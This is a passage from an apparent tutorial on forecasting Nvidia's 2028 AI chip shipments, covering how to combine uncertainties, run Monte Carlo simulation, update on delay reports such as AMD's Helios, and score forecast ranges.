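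Adding Nomura's expected 3% growth in AI servers in 2028 brings the revenue-based estimate to 8.8 million packages. There is no track record to show which of the two methods is more accurate, so the example uses the midpoint of 7.2 and 8.8 million, which is 8 million. The 90% range is a factor of 1.6 either way, from 5 million to about 13 million. It is wider than the range from the three limits because several errors, such as a fall in demand, could affect all three together, and because the conversion factors are guesses.

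The 8 million packages include the Rubin Ultras in the scenario tree, so a forecaster should subtract the Ultras from that total, not add them to it. The total already allows for a memory shortage, so a shortage in the tree should change how many of the packages are Rubin Ultras without lowering the total again.

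## Combining the uncertainties

Each input to the 2028 forecast now has its own range. The width of the combined range depends on the size of each input's error and on how strongly the errors are correlated. Combining all the worst cases would make the range too wide, because they are unlikely to happen at once, while using only the widest input's range would make it too narrow.

### Adding ranges on a logarithmic scale

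When a forecaster multiplies inputs, their logarithms add, so the arithmetic is easiest in logarithms. On a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. If an input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and its 90% range is within a factor *k* of the median, the standard deviation of its logarithm is

σ = ln *k* ÷ 1.645

The square of σ is the variance. To combine several inputs, the forecaster adds their variances, plus twice the covariance of each pair:

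total variance = sum of σ² for each input + 2 × sum of (ρ × σ₁ × σ₂) for each pair

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in a pair. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The combined 90% range is then within a factor of

e^(1.645 × √total variance)

Suppose a forecast multiplies three inputs, each known to within a factor of 1.5. Each σ is 0.405 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.25, and each variance is about 0.06.

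| Correlation between each pair | Total variance | Combined 90% range is within a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.4 |

Because the formula squares each σ, the widest input counts for much more than the others. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, for example, the price of a GPU in a GB300 system is the GB200 price ($33,000 to $42,000) plus a premium of 10–20%. Epoch AI assumes the price and premium are uncorrelated and gets $38,000 to $49,000, which matches the formula's result. Assuming perfect correlation would widen the range only to about $36,000 to $50,000, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the GB200 price.

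All the ranges have to cover the same probability before they go into the formula. Epoch AI's estimates for data centres usually have 80% ranges within a factor of 1.5 of the median. An 80% range spans only 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, so the matching 90% range is within a factor of about 1.7. Epoch AI made this conversion for an Amazon site in Mississippi, widening the range from 213,000–480,000 chips to 190,000–540,000.

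Division works the same way, except that the covariance changes sign. Strong demand raises both Nvidia's revenue and its prices, so when a forecaster divides revenue by price to estimate units, the errors partly cancel. If revenue and price are each known to within a factor of 1.3, units are known to within 1.45 when the errors are independent, but to within 1.3 when their correlation is 0.5.

### Errors with a shared cause

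In chip forecasts, most correlations widen the range. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market for high-bandwidth memory, and an older figure in the same study places 92% of the most advanced processor manufacturing in Taiwan. A problem at TSMC could therefore reduce the number of processors, slow the packaging of finished dies and delay Feynman, all in the same year.

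Demand is another shared cause of shortfalls. If AI companies run short of money in 2027, Nvidia will order fewer wafers, memory makers will postpone new lines, and buyers will take longer to install the chips they have. These would look like three separate shortfalls in a spreadsheet. Adding up several chipmakers doesn't narrow the range much, because Google's and AMD's chips depend on many of the same suppliers and the same demand for AI.

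Forecasters rarely have enough data to measure these correlations. They can guess a value for ρ, but it is usually easier to make the shared cause a separate variable in the model and let it affect every input that depends on it. Garland and Heneghan (2026) did this in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, which simulates how much electricity universities use for AI. They didn't know the design of the commercial models, so they chose one of four possible designs at random for each simulated university and used it for all that university's requests. Choosing a new design for every request would have averaged out the uncertainty.

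It is also easy to mistakenly treat errors in quarterly chip sales as independent. Epoch AI notes that most of its 90% ranges are within a factor of about 1.5. If the errors in four equal quarters were independent, the annual total would be known to within a factor of about 1.2. But if the error comes from a wrong average price, that price is probably wrong in all four quarters, and the annual total is no more certain than each quarter's.

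### Monte Carlo simulation

The logarithmic formula only works for inputs that multiply or divide and are roughly lognormal. It can't handle chip supply limited by the scarcest of three parts, a scenario tree with a cluster of outcomes near zero, or a launch date that may fall outside the year. These cases need Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every uncertain input at random, calculates the result, repeats this thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results as the forecast.

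Nvidia reports its H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has faster memory. To estimate the total memory bandwidth shipped, Epoch AI modeled the switch from the H100 to the H200 by fitting an S-curve to six public data points, then carried the curve's uncertainty through to the total.

To draw from a lognormal distribution, the computer takes a random number *z* from a standard bell curve and calculates

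input = median × e^(σ × *z*)

For a second input with correlation ρ, the simulation uses ρ × *z* + √(1 − ρ²) × *z*′, where *z*′ is a new random number. To draw a launch date, it picks a percentile at random and looks up the matching date. For a scenario tree, it picks one of the tree's endpoints according to their probabilities.

Scenarios can't be combined into a single probability distribution unless each one has a probability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) runs separate simulations for conservative, median and aggressive scenarios, which predict 61, 235 and 528 very large models by 2030, respectively. The range around each prediction leaves out the almost ninefold difference between the conservative and aggressive scenarios.

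The shape of a distribution usually matters less than its width. In January 2026, Epoch AI switched its price inputs for AMD chips and Google TPUs to lognormal distributions, which it already used for Nvidia, according to its *Changelog*. AMD's had been uniform (equally likely anywhere in the range), and Google's had followed a bell curve. Epoch AI's reason was that the price-performance of chips changes exponentially, but the switch had only a minor effect on its medians and ranges. It would matter more for a very uncertain price, because a bell curve with a 90% range of plus or minus 100% has a 5% chance of a negative price.

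The median of a simulation's results can differ from the result of setting every input to its median. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates the emissions of AI video generation using 10,000 draws, and the medians for the separate parts add up to about 5% less than the median of the total. The means of the parts do add up to the mean of the total, so anyone who plans to sum forecasts for several chipmakers needs each forecast's mean as well as its median.

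### The 2028 simulation

The running example has six uncertain inputs. Four come from the earlier estimates: the total number of packages, the scenario tree for Rubin Ultra, Rubin Ultra's rating and Feynman's launch date. The other two are Feynman's rating and the share of older chips still on sale.

Hopper is the best precedent for the older chips. TrendForce expected it to make up 7% of Nvidia's high-end GPUs in 2026, when Blackwell was the main product and Rubin was new. Blackwell should be in a similar position in 2028. The example uses a median share of 10%, because Blackwell doesn't need the scarce N3 wafers, and a 90% range from 4% to 25%.

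Nvidia has not published an 8-bit rating for Feynman, so the example keeps the invented figure of 15 H100e and allows a factor of 1.5 either way. Blackwell and Rubin each shipped roughly 300,000 packages in their first quarter. The example assumes Feynman takes six months to ramp to 500,000 packages a month, which gives about the same first-quarter total. The earliest dates in Feynman's distribution are also a guess, with the 5th percentile set at mid-June 2028.

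All the chips share the same total. Each Rubin Ultra, Feynman or Blackwell therefore takes the place of an ordinary Rubin:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    units     = lognormal(median 8 million, factor 1.6)
    blackwell = units × lognormal(median 0.10, factor 2.5)
    ultra     = packages at a random end of the scenario tree
    feynman   = packages shipped by 31 December 2028,
                given a random launch date
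    rubin     = units − blackwell − ultra − feynman

    total     = 2.5 × blackwell
              + 8.4 × rubin
              + lognormal(median 8.8, factor 1.1) × ultra
              + lognormal(median 15, factor 1.5) × feynman
    save total

sort the totals
report the 500th, 5,000th and 9,500th
```

The median is about 65 million H100e, and the 90% range runs from about 41 to 104 million, which is within a factor of 1.6 of the median. Ten thousand draws are plenty, because the random error in the 5th percentile is about 1%. More draws would reduce that error without improving the guesses used as inputs.

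The forecaster can find out which input matters most by moving each one in turn from its 5th to its 95th percentile while holding the others at their medians. Coignion and colleagues ranked their inputs this way and found that the carbon intensity of the electricity grid dominated their emissions estimate. The 5th and 95th percentiles for electricity use differed by a factor of 2.4, but those for emissions differed by a factor of 17.

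| Input changed | 2028 total, million H100e |
| --- | --- |
| Total packages | 40 to 101 |
| Feynman's launch date | 63 to 75 |
| Blackwell's share | 56 to 66 |
| Rubin Ultra's rating | 62 to 65 |
| Number of Rubin Ultras | 63 to 64 |
| Feynman's rating | No visible change |

The number of packages accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. Knowing it exactly would shrink the range to about 57–77 million, while knowing every other input exactly would hardly narrow the range.

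Most details of Nvidia's roadmap have little effect on the total. Even the Kyber rack changes it by only about a million H100e, since ordinary Rubins can replace the missing Rubin Ultras. Feynman's timing matters more, but only if the chip is early.

Changing one input at a time can hide interactions between inputs. Feynman's rating seems irrelevant in the table because at the median launch date, in late November, Nvidia ships only about 20,000 Feynmans before the year ends. If the chip launches in mid-June, the same range of ratings moves the total by more than 20 million H100e. Runs with an early Feynman launch also raise the simulation's median to 65 million H100e, compared with 63 million when every input is set to its median.

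The simulation draws the inputs independently, which makes the range too narrow. A good year at TSMC would probably mean more packages, fewer Blackwells and an earlier Feynman. A correlation of 0.5 between the number of packages and the combined effect of everything else would widen the range from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.7. The change is small because one input is much more uncertain than the rest.

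### How error grows with the horizon

A small difference in annual growth becomes a large difference in compute after a few years. Compute that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years, while compute that triples every year grows 81-fold, about five times as much. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's earlier growth estimate of 3.3× a year, with a 90% range from 2.7× to 4.1×. Four-year forecasts made from the two ends of that range also differ by a factor of about five.

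This assumes that growth is steady. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) allows for unsteady growth by modelling the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change in the logarithm of cost is a constant trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a technology that falls behind its old path in a bad year isn't expected to catch up.

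The variance of the forecast error after τ years is then

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/*m* term comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, an error that the forecast repeats every year. It starts small and grows faster, and it overtakes the shocks once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

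Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors to polyester. From each past year, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared the forecasts with actual costs. This produced more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the formula described the errors well. They also found that shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors somewhat larger than the simple formula implies.

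In their data, *K* is 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM (ordinary computer memory). The next table uses an illustrative 0.3. It also accounts for a forecaster with little data having to estimate *K* as well as the trend.

| Years ahead | 90% range if the trend is known exactly | With 20 past changes | With 5 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Within a factor of 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
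| 4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.6 |

AI chip sales are closer to the last column, since Epoch AI's quarterly data start in 2022. The true range could be even wider. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, and AI compute grows faster than almost any technology in their sample. Epoch AI estimates that growth fell from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5× a year since, a larger drop than a *K* of 0.3 would normally produce. But Farmer and Lafond's data are costs, and shipments may behave differently.

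The 2028 simulation has a narrower range than this because it also uses supply estimates based on factories already under way. A 2030 forecast has to rely on factories that nobody has started, so a detailed model would lose most of that advantage.

### Discounting twice

The simulation includes a delay for Feynman but no general discount for delays. Adding one would be a mistake, because some of its sources have already lowered their numbers. Nomura's forecast of 1.63 million Rubins in 2026, for example, already includes a 19% cut for memory, packaging and cooling problems. A forecaster who cut it by another 19% for the same problems would get 1.32 million.

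Double discounting is most likely when several people adjust the same number in turn. An analyst lowers a company's target by 20%, a research group lowers the analyst's figure by 20% to be safe, and a forecaster takes off another 20% to account for the planning fallacy. The result is about half the original target, although each of them expected a shortfall of only 20%. The simplest protection is to record next to each input who produced it, when, and which problems they had already allowed for.

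Some corrections are hard to spot. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its code had used higher prices for Nvidia's chips than intended. Fixing the mistake raised its count of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia seemed to have disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. A forecaster who didn't know this might treat the rough match with Nvidia's disclosure as independent confirmation of the prices, or adjust the prices towards the disclosure a second time.

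### When the model itself is wrong

All the ranges so far assume that the model has the right structure. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 chip went wrong because their model did not. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of the chips, based mainly on the size of two large data-centre sites. In a note in its sales data, it described itself as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. The error was in the assumption about how the sites related to the total, so more careful estimates of each site's size would not have fixed it.

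Even a small change in assumptions can shift an estimate of compute more than an estimate of the number of chips. When Epoch AI revised its assumption about how quickly Google switches to new TPU generations, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their compute rose by 36%.

Models can also leave out something that affects the whole industry. The consultancy Creative Strategies admits that its old models underestimated how much demand each new accelerator would create (*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*). Nvidia later earned, in a single quarter, 60% of what one of those models had predicted for the entire AI compute market in 2027. Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel such errors, because forecasters tend to share the same assumptions. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several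 decades.

Forecasters can include model error by multiplying the result by one more lognormal input, with a median of 1 and a width chosen by judgement. Epoch AI's error for Trainium2 was a factor of 1.8, but its total for Nvidia was within about 7% of Huang's count in H100e. The Nvidia total was an estimate of past sales, though, and a forecast can go wrong in more ways. With an illustrative width of a factor of 1.7, the 90% range for 2028 widens from a factor of 1.6 to about 2.0, which gives a range of 32 to 132 million H100e.

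### A check against the plain trend

A detailed model can have errors that are hard to notice by examining the model itself, so it helps to compare it with a much simpler one. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia add up to about 3.3 million H100e in 2024, counting each B200 as 2.5 H100e. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the industry's growth at about 2.5× a year. If Nvidia grew at that rate for four years, it would reach about 130 million H100e in 2028. This figure needs no discount for delays, because the trend already includes the effect of Blackwell's delays.

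For 2028, the trend is twice the simulation's median of 65 million H100e. The gap looks smaller as a growth rate, since the median would still mean average growth of 2.1× a year from 2024. But if Nvidia kept up with the trend through 2026, its growth would have to fall to about 1.8× a year in 2027 and 2028 to match the median.

Nomura's forecast of almost flat AI server shipments in 2028 and Rubin Ultra's small gain over Rubin are among the good reasons to expect a slowdown. The industry's trend also includes Google, whose shipments have been growing quickly. An older Epoch AI estimate for Nvidia alone puts growth in installed compute at 2.3× a year since 2019. Using that rate for shipments gives 93 million H100e.

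Forecasters can also check the trend by working out what it would require. Reaching 130 million H100e would take more than 15 million Rubins at 8.4 H100e each, about twice what the estimated supply of N3 wafers would allow. These chips would need nearly 40 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity and, at an illustrative $65,000 each, would cost about $1 trillion. Epoch AI describes total capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year. When Epoch AI made a similar check in its forecast of large AI models, it found the implied power demand for 2030 unreasonably high and lowered its assumption about investment.

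Still, forecasts that relied on visible supply limits in 2023 were far too low. An outside forecast from August of that year put the industry's CoWoS capacity in 2025 at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, according to Creative Strategies. The lowest estimate for the end of 2026 was 90,000. Supply can grow past limits that look firm two years ahead when customers are willing to pay.

The example therefore gives the trend some weight, though less than the simulation. Moving the median a quarter of the way towards the trend on a logarithmic scale gives 65 × 2^0.25, or about 77 million H100e. With the same factor of 2.0 either way, the 90% range is roughly 38 to 156 million. The weight of a quarter is a guess, and a weight of one half would give a median of 92 million, so a forecaster who trusts trends more than supply estimates would reach a higher number.

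### Rare disruptions

A war or blockade around Taiwan doesn't fit into any of these ranges because it could stop most of Nvidia's output, rather than lower it by 20%. Widening a lognormal distribution enough to cover that outcome would also add absurdly high outcomes, so it is better to give the disruption a separate branch with its own probability.

Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 3% chance of a crisis that removes nearly all of Nvidia's 2028 shipments. Estimates of the real risk vary a lot. Including this risk lowers the median by only about 2%, to 76 million H100e, and barely changes the top of the range. But the crisis accounts for three of the five percentage points of probability below the 5th percentile, so the bottom of the range falls from 38 million to about 32 million H100e.

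If the chance of a crisis were above 5%, the 5th percentile would be a year with almost no shipments, and the published range would run from nearly zero to 150 million. That would be correct but not very useful. It would be clearer to give the range without a crisis and state the probability of a crisis next to it. Leaving the crisis out without saying so is worse than either option, because readers will assume that a 90% range covers everything.

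### How many digits to report

The final forecast is that Nvidia will ship about 75 million H100e in 2028, with a 90% range of 30 to 150 million. The calculation gave 76 million and a range of 32 to 155 million, but the extra digits would be misleading because a different guess for the weight of the trend would move the median by more than 10 million.

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, follow a similar rule when they estimate that training popular open AI models produced about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. Rounding should wait until the final answer. Epoch AI keeps figures such as 147,645 A100s unrounded in its dataset because this makes totals slightly more accurate, but it warns readers not to take those figures as precise.

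One significant digit is often enough for the ends of a range, and two are enough for the median. A forecaster who updates a forecast every month may want to keep a third digit privately, to see which way the forecast is moving.

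## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

Nvidia will publish eight more sets of quarterly results before the end of 2028, and each one should change the forecast of its 2028 shipments a little. News from suppliers, customers and journalists, and sometimes the absence of news, should change it too.

### When a product has not shipped yet

Each day that passes without a launch rules out part of the date distribution. The forecaster removes the dates that have passed and rescales the rest:

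new chance by a later date = (old chance by that date − old chance by today) ÷ (1 − old chance by today)

The starting distribution for Feynman gave about a 20% chance of shipping by the start of August 2028 and 58% by the end of the year. If Feynman hasn't shipped by the start of August, the chance of it shipping in 2028 falls to (0.58 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or about 48%. The median moves from late November 2028 to mid-January 2029.

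First shipments followed first samples by about two months for the GB300 and roughly six for Blackwell and Rubin. If no customer has Feynman samples by November 2028, a 2028 launch would require a shorter gap than any of these. Once samples are out, the forecaster can work from these gaps instead of past delays relative to promises made 19 months ahead, which gives a much narrower range.

### The Helios dispute

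News about delays is harder to use, because the company often denies it. AMD had promised Helios, its first rack-scale system, with 72 MI455X accelerators, for the second half of 2026. In February 2026, an update to a SemiAnalysis benchmark predicted only samples and low-volume production in that half. SemiAnalysis said manufacturing delays would push the mass ramp and "first production tokens" (the first output from real use) to the second quarter of 2027 (The Next Platform, *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track*, 2026).

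AMD's software chief, Anush Elangovan, replied that the system was "On target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. In another post he specified "shipments". Killian, in *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch*, pointed out that this word can mean anything from early test chips to deployment in volume. Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data-centre business, was more specific on a call with investors, where he denied a rumoured overheating problem and said AMD was highly confident of ramping Helios "in high volume" in the second half.

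Before AMD launched Helios in July, chief executive Lisa Su said that lead customers were receiving samples and that the ramp was on track, according to Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*. At the launch, AMD said Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). OpenAI expected to switch on its first racks in the fourth quarter and add more throughout 2027, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026).

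That week, another SemiAnalysis article, *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), praised the chip but reported that rack production was slow. Each rack used the kind of loose internal cables that Nvidia had dropped from its Rubin rack after they caused trouble in the GB200. Each also needed more than 550 extra chips to clean up signals, and the backplane, which connects the GPUs to the switches, had reliability problems.

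In August, AMD (2026) told investors that Helios was beginning to ramp. On 3 November, Su said that AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks online and were running models on them. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions as Helios moves its AI business* (Hsiao, 2026) confirms that AMD had earned its first revenue from Helios. But *AMD forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates as data-center growth accelerates* (Reuters, 2026) described the initial systems as still under test at Meta.

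Su expected a large increase in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro would begin shipping racks too. On 2 December, HPE was still "slated to ship" them, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* (2026), but that article may just repeat a plan HPE announced a year earlier.

| Milestone | SemiAnalysis, February 2026 | AMD, February 2026 | Known by early December 2026 |
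| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First shipments | Second half of 2026, in low volume | Second half of 2026 | Reached by early November at the latest |
| First customer use | Second quarter of 2027 | No date | Five customers running models, at least partly as tests |
| Mass ramp | Second quarter of 2027 | "High volume" in the second half of 2026 | Unsettled |

Elangovan's denial hardly contradicted SemiAnalysis's report, since both were right about first shipments. SemiAnalysis looks wrong about first customer use, unless all five customers were only testing. The main conflict is between Norrod's "high volume" and SemiAnalysis's "mass production ramp", and neither phrase specifies a number.

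AMD expects revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth. If Helios racks accounted for the whole increase and sold for an illustrative $4 million each, AMD would ship roughly 900 more racks than in the third quarter, or about 65,000 more accelerators. This estimate may be too high because sales of server processors are also growing quickly.

Kovar also reports that customers plan about 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments in 2027. If an MI455X needs as much power as a Rubin, the plans amount to about 300,000 accelerators a quarter. AMD could reasonably call 900 racks a high volume for a new product, and SemiAnalysis could reasonably say the mass ramp came in 2027.

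A forecaster with an exact count of accelerators could still misjudge how much compute they provide. According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's orders are for a custom version with half the compute dies and memory stacks of the standard one.

### Updating on a report and a denial

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

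new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if there is a delay ÷ chance of seeing it if there is not

The forecaster first has to define "delay", which in this example means that AMD ships fewer than 1,000 Helios racks by the end of 2026. The probabilities and ratios are illustrative.

Suppose the forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the delay is real. A report like SemiAnalysis's is four times as likely if the delay is real as if it is not, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. AMD then denies the delay. Companies deny such reports almost regardless of whether they are true, so suppose the chance of a denial is 76% if the delay is real and 95% if it is not. The ratio is 0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 0.8, so the odds fall to 3.2 to 1 and the probability of a delay to 3.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 76%.

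Silence would have been much stronger evidence than the denial. With the same numbers, its likelihood ratio would have been 0.24 ÷ 0.05 = 4.8, raising the probability to 95%.

Norrod's statement should get a lower ratio than Elangovan's, because a promise of high volume made to investors would have worse consequences if it proved wrong. Suppose the ratio is 0.5. Both men speak for the same company, so the forecaster should replace 0.8 with 0.5 rather than multiply by both. The odds are then 4 × 0.5 = 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

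The new probability changes the balance between two possible dates. Suppose the mass ramp starts on 1 October 2026 if there is no delay and on 1 May 2027 if there is. As in a scenario tree, the forecaster should keep both dates instead of averaging them. The standard deviation is

gap between the dates × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability of a delay. With a seven-month gap, it falls only from 3.5 months at even odds to 3.0 months at 76%. For a forecaster who began with a 10% chance of delay, the report alone would raise the probability to 31% and the standard deviation from 2.1 months to 3.2. Good evidence can therefore widen a range.

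### Estimating the ratios

In principle, the ratio for a report comes from counting. If journalists reported delays for eight out of ten products that were late and two out of ten that were punctual, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In practice, forecasters are more likely to know how often reports proved right, which they can convert:

likelihood ratio = (right reports ÷ wrong reports) ÷ (late products ÷ punctual products)

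If four in five reports of a delay prove right, the likelihood ratio for such a report is 4 when half of all products are late. The ratio falls to about 2.7 when 60% are late, as three of Nvidia's five dated generations were.

The reports of delays to Blackwell in 2024 and to Microsoft's second Maia chip in 2025 were right, and the Kyber and Helios reports are unresolved, so there are only two cases to count. With no wrong reports, the formula gives an infinite ratio. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary case of each kind, which makes three right and one wrong, or odds of 3. Dividing by 1.5, the odds implied by the 60% late share, gives a ratio of 2, and the probability after AMD's first denial would then be 62% instead of 76%. The ratio of 4 therefore gives SemiAnalysis's reports more weight than this calculation supports, though two cases can't show that it is wrong.

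When a company denies a report, the forecaster should record exactly what it denied. In 2024, Nvidia responded to the report of a Blackwell delay by saying that production would ramp later that year, which was true despite the delay. A general denial should get a likelihood ratio near 1, and a denial that names a milestone, a quantity and a date should get a lower ratio.

The Next Platform offered a reason to trust AMD, which is that a delay this large would matter to investors, and AMD could have been in trouble with US regulators if it had known of one and left it out of its 3 February results. But the article also notes that the delay could have arisen after that date. AMD's public schedule was also only "the second half", so it could slip by months without any announcement.

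### Which evidence to watch

| Evidence | When it usually appears | What it helps estimate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase commitments | Several quarters before shipment | Planned volume | Often covers many products |
| Memory qualification | Months before shipment | Whether the date is feasible | Yields can still be low |
| Final datasheet | Around the start of volume production | Performance per unit | Little information about volume |
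| Company guidance | About a quarter ahead | Near-term revenue | Mixes products and prices |
| Suppliers' monthly revenue | Within weeks of the month's end | Current output | Mixes customers and products |
| First customer installations | After first shipment | Whether the system works | A few racks are enough |

Suppliers' revenue is the most frequently reported of these. Taiwan requires listed companies, including TSMC and many server makers, to publish each month's sales by the tenth of the next month. A jump in one server maker's sales may come from any of its customers, so a rise across several suppliers of the same product is better evidence.

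Purchase commitments are strongest when the buyer would lose money by cancelling. Reuters reports that Meta's agreement with AMD is for "up to" $60 billion of chips over five years, which is a maximum, not a minimum. The agreement also lets Meta buy as much as 10% of AMD. Shan and colleagues estimate that such share deals could return to Meta and OpenAI up to 105% of the price of the chips, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Both customers gain when investors are optimistic about AMD, so their public enthusiasm for Helios is not independent evidence.

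News about memory affects some products more than others. Nvidia wanted HBM4 that ran about 40% faster than AMD's, so trouble reaching high speeds is stronger evidence of a delay to Rubin than to Helios. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that memory makers had resolved the problems that held back Rubin, but Nomura's November cut, which it blamed partly on HBM4 yields, suggests they had not.

Changes to a chip's specifications can be signs of a shortage. AMD raised the MI455X's bandwidth from 19.6 to 23.3 TB/s but dropped a plan to put up to a terabyte of slower memory beside each chip. Shan and colleagues attribute the dropped plan to tight supply. Peddie (2026) reports in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD added the MI450X in November, with less memory than the MI455X but the same throughput. A forecaster could treat the dropped plan and the new chip as weak evidence that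 memory supply limits AMD's output.

For Nvidia's 2028 total, the most useful evidence is about the number of packages, currently estimated at 8 million, within a factor of 1.6. Suppose that in late 2027, new commitments and supplier guidance point to 10 million, within a factor of 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, the weight on the new estimate is

old variance ÷ (old variance + new variance)

which is about 0.66. The combined estimate is 8 × (10 ÷ 8)^0.66, or 9.3 million, within a factor of 1.3. This assumes independent errors. If both estimates use the same analyst's wafer figures, the range should narrow less.

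### How revisions go wrong

The Helios report shows how easily one source can look like several. Tom's Hardware, HotHardware, Wccftech and The Next Platform all covered the same SemiAnalysis sentence. A forecaster who started at even odds and treated these as four independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would reach odds of 256 to 1, or 99.6%, instead of the 4 to 1, or 80%, that the evidence supported.

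The claim also changed as it was retold. Wccftech's *The Race for the Best AI Infrastructure Heats Up* described "almost a year's delay", but the midpoints of AMD's and SemiAnalysis's windows are about seven and a half months apart. The suggested causes included the new 2-nanometre manufacturing process, heat and the links between chips. These were competing guesses about the cause of one alleged delay, and having several of them did not make the delay more likely.

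Forecasters can also react too strongly to weak rumours. In February, Tom's Hardware relayed an analyst's note suggesting that Rubin was three to six months ahead of schedule and might ship by the end of June. But Nvidia first reported Rubin shipments for the quarter that ended on 25 October. A forecaster who had made Rubin's expected date four months earlier would have had to move it back.

Forecasters can test for overreaction by adding up the squared changes in each forecast. If their probabilities are sound, the total for a forecast that starts at *p* should average *p* × (1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Moving from 50% to 80% and back three times gives 0.54. One forecast can exceed the expected total by chance, but if most do, the forecaster is giving rumours too much weight.

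The opposite mistake is to correct the median after a surprise but keep the same width. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% range of five months either side of the median, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the right range is ten months either side. The product then arrives nine months late. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, that slip is about 13 times as likely under the wider range, which raises the probability that the wider range is right from 20% to about 77%. The next forecast should therefore have a much wider range, even if its median is now correct.

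### A dated log of changes

A log makes these mistakes easier to find. Each entry needs the date, the evidence and its original source, the ratio, the new probability and the reason. The example below returns to the question of whether AMD will ship fewer than 1,000 Helios racks by the end of 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Ratio | Chance of delay | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | None | – | 50% | Starting estimate |
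| February | SemiAnalysis reports a delay | 4 | 80% | Specific claim about the mass ramp |
| February | Other outlets repeat it | 1 | 80% | Same source |
| February | Elangovan denies it | 0.8 | 76% | Vague about volume |
| February | Norrod promises high volume | 0.5, replacing 0.8 | 67% | More specific, same company |
| July | AMD launches Helios | 1 | 67% | Expected with or without a delay |
| July | SemiAnalysis reports slow rack production | 1.5 | 75% | New details, but same firm as in February |
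| November | AMD reports volume chip shipments and first racks online | 0.5 | 60% | Real progress, but no rack count |
| December | HPE has yet to ship | 1 | 60% | Possibly old news |

The forecaster should add new entries instead of editing old ones, because people tend to remember their past forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. The log also makes corrections easy. If the July article turned out to rely on the same supplier as the February report, the forecaster could add an entry dividing the odds by 1.5, which would return the probability to 50%.

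## Testing the ranges against what happened

A dated log shows how a forecast changed, but to check whether its ranges were the right width, a forecaster has to compare many past ranges with the outcomes. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated ranges. Over many forecasts, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% ranges. If nearly all the misses are on one side, the medians are probably biased.

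A good test has to penalise wide ranges as well as measure coverage, because coverage alone is easy to game. A forecaster who gives a range from zero to a trillion H100e nine times, and a very narrow range the tenth time, will probably get exactly 90% coverage from ten useless forecasts.

### Scoring a range

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines width and misses. For a 90% range it is

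score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the outcome

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower scores are better.

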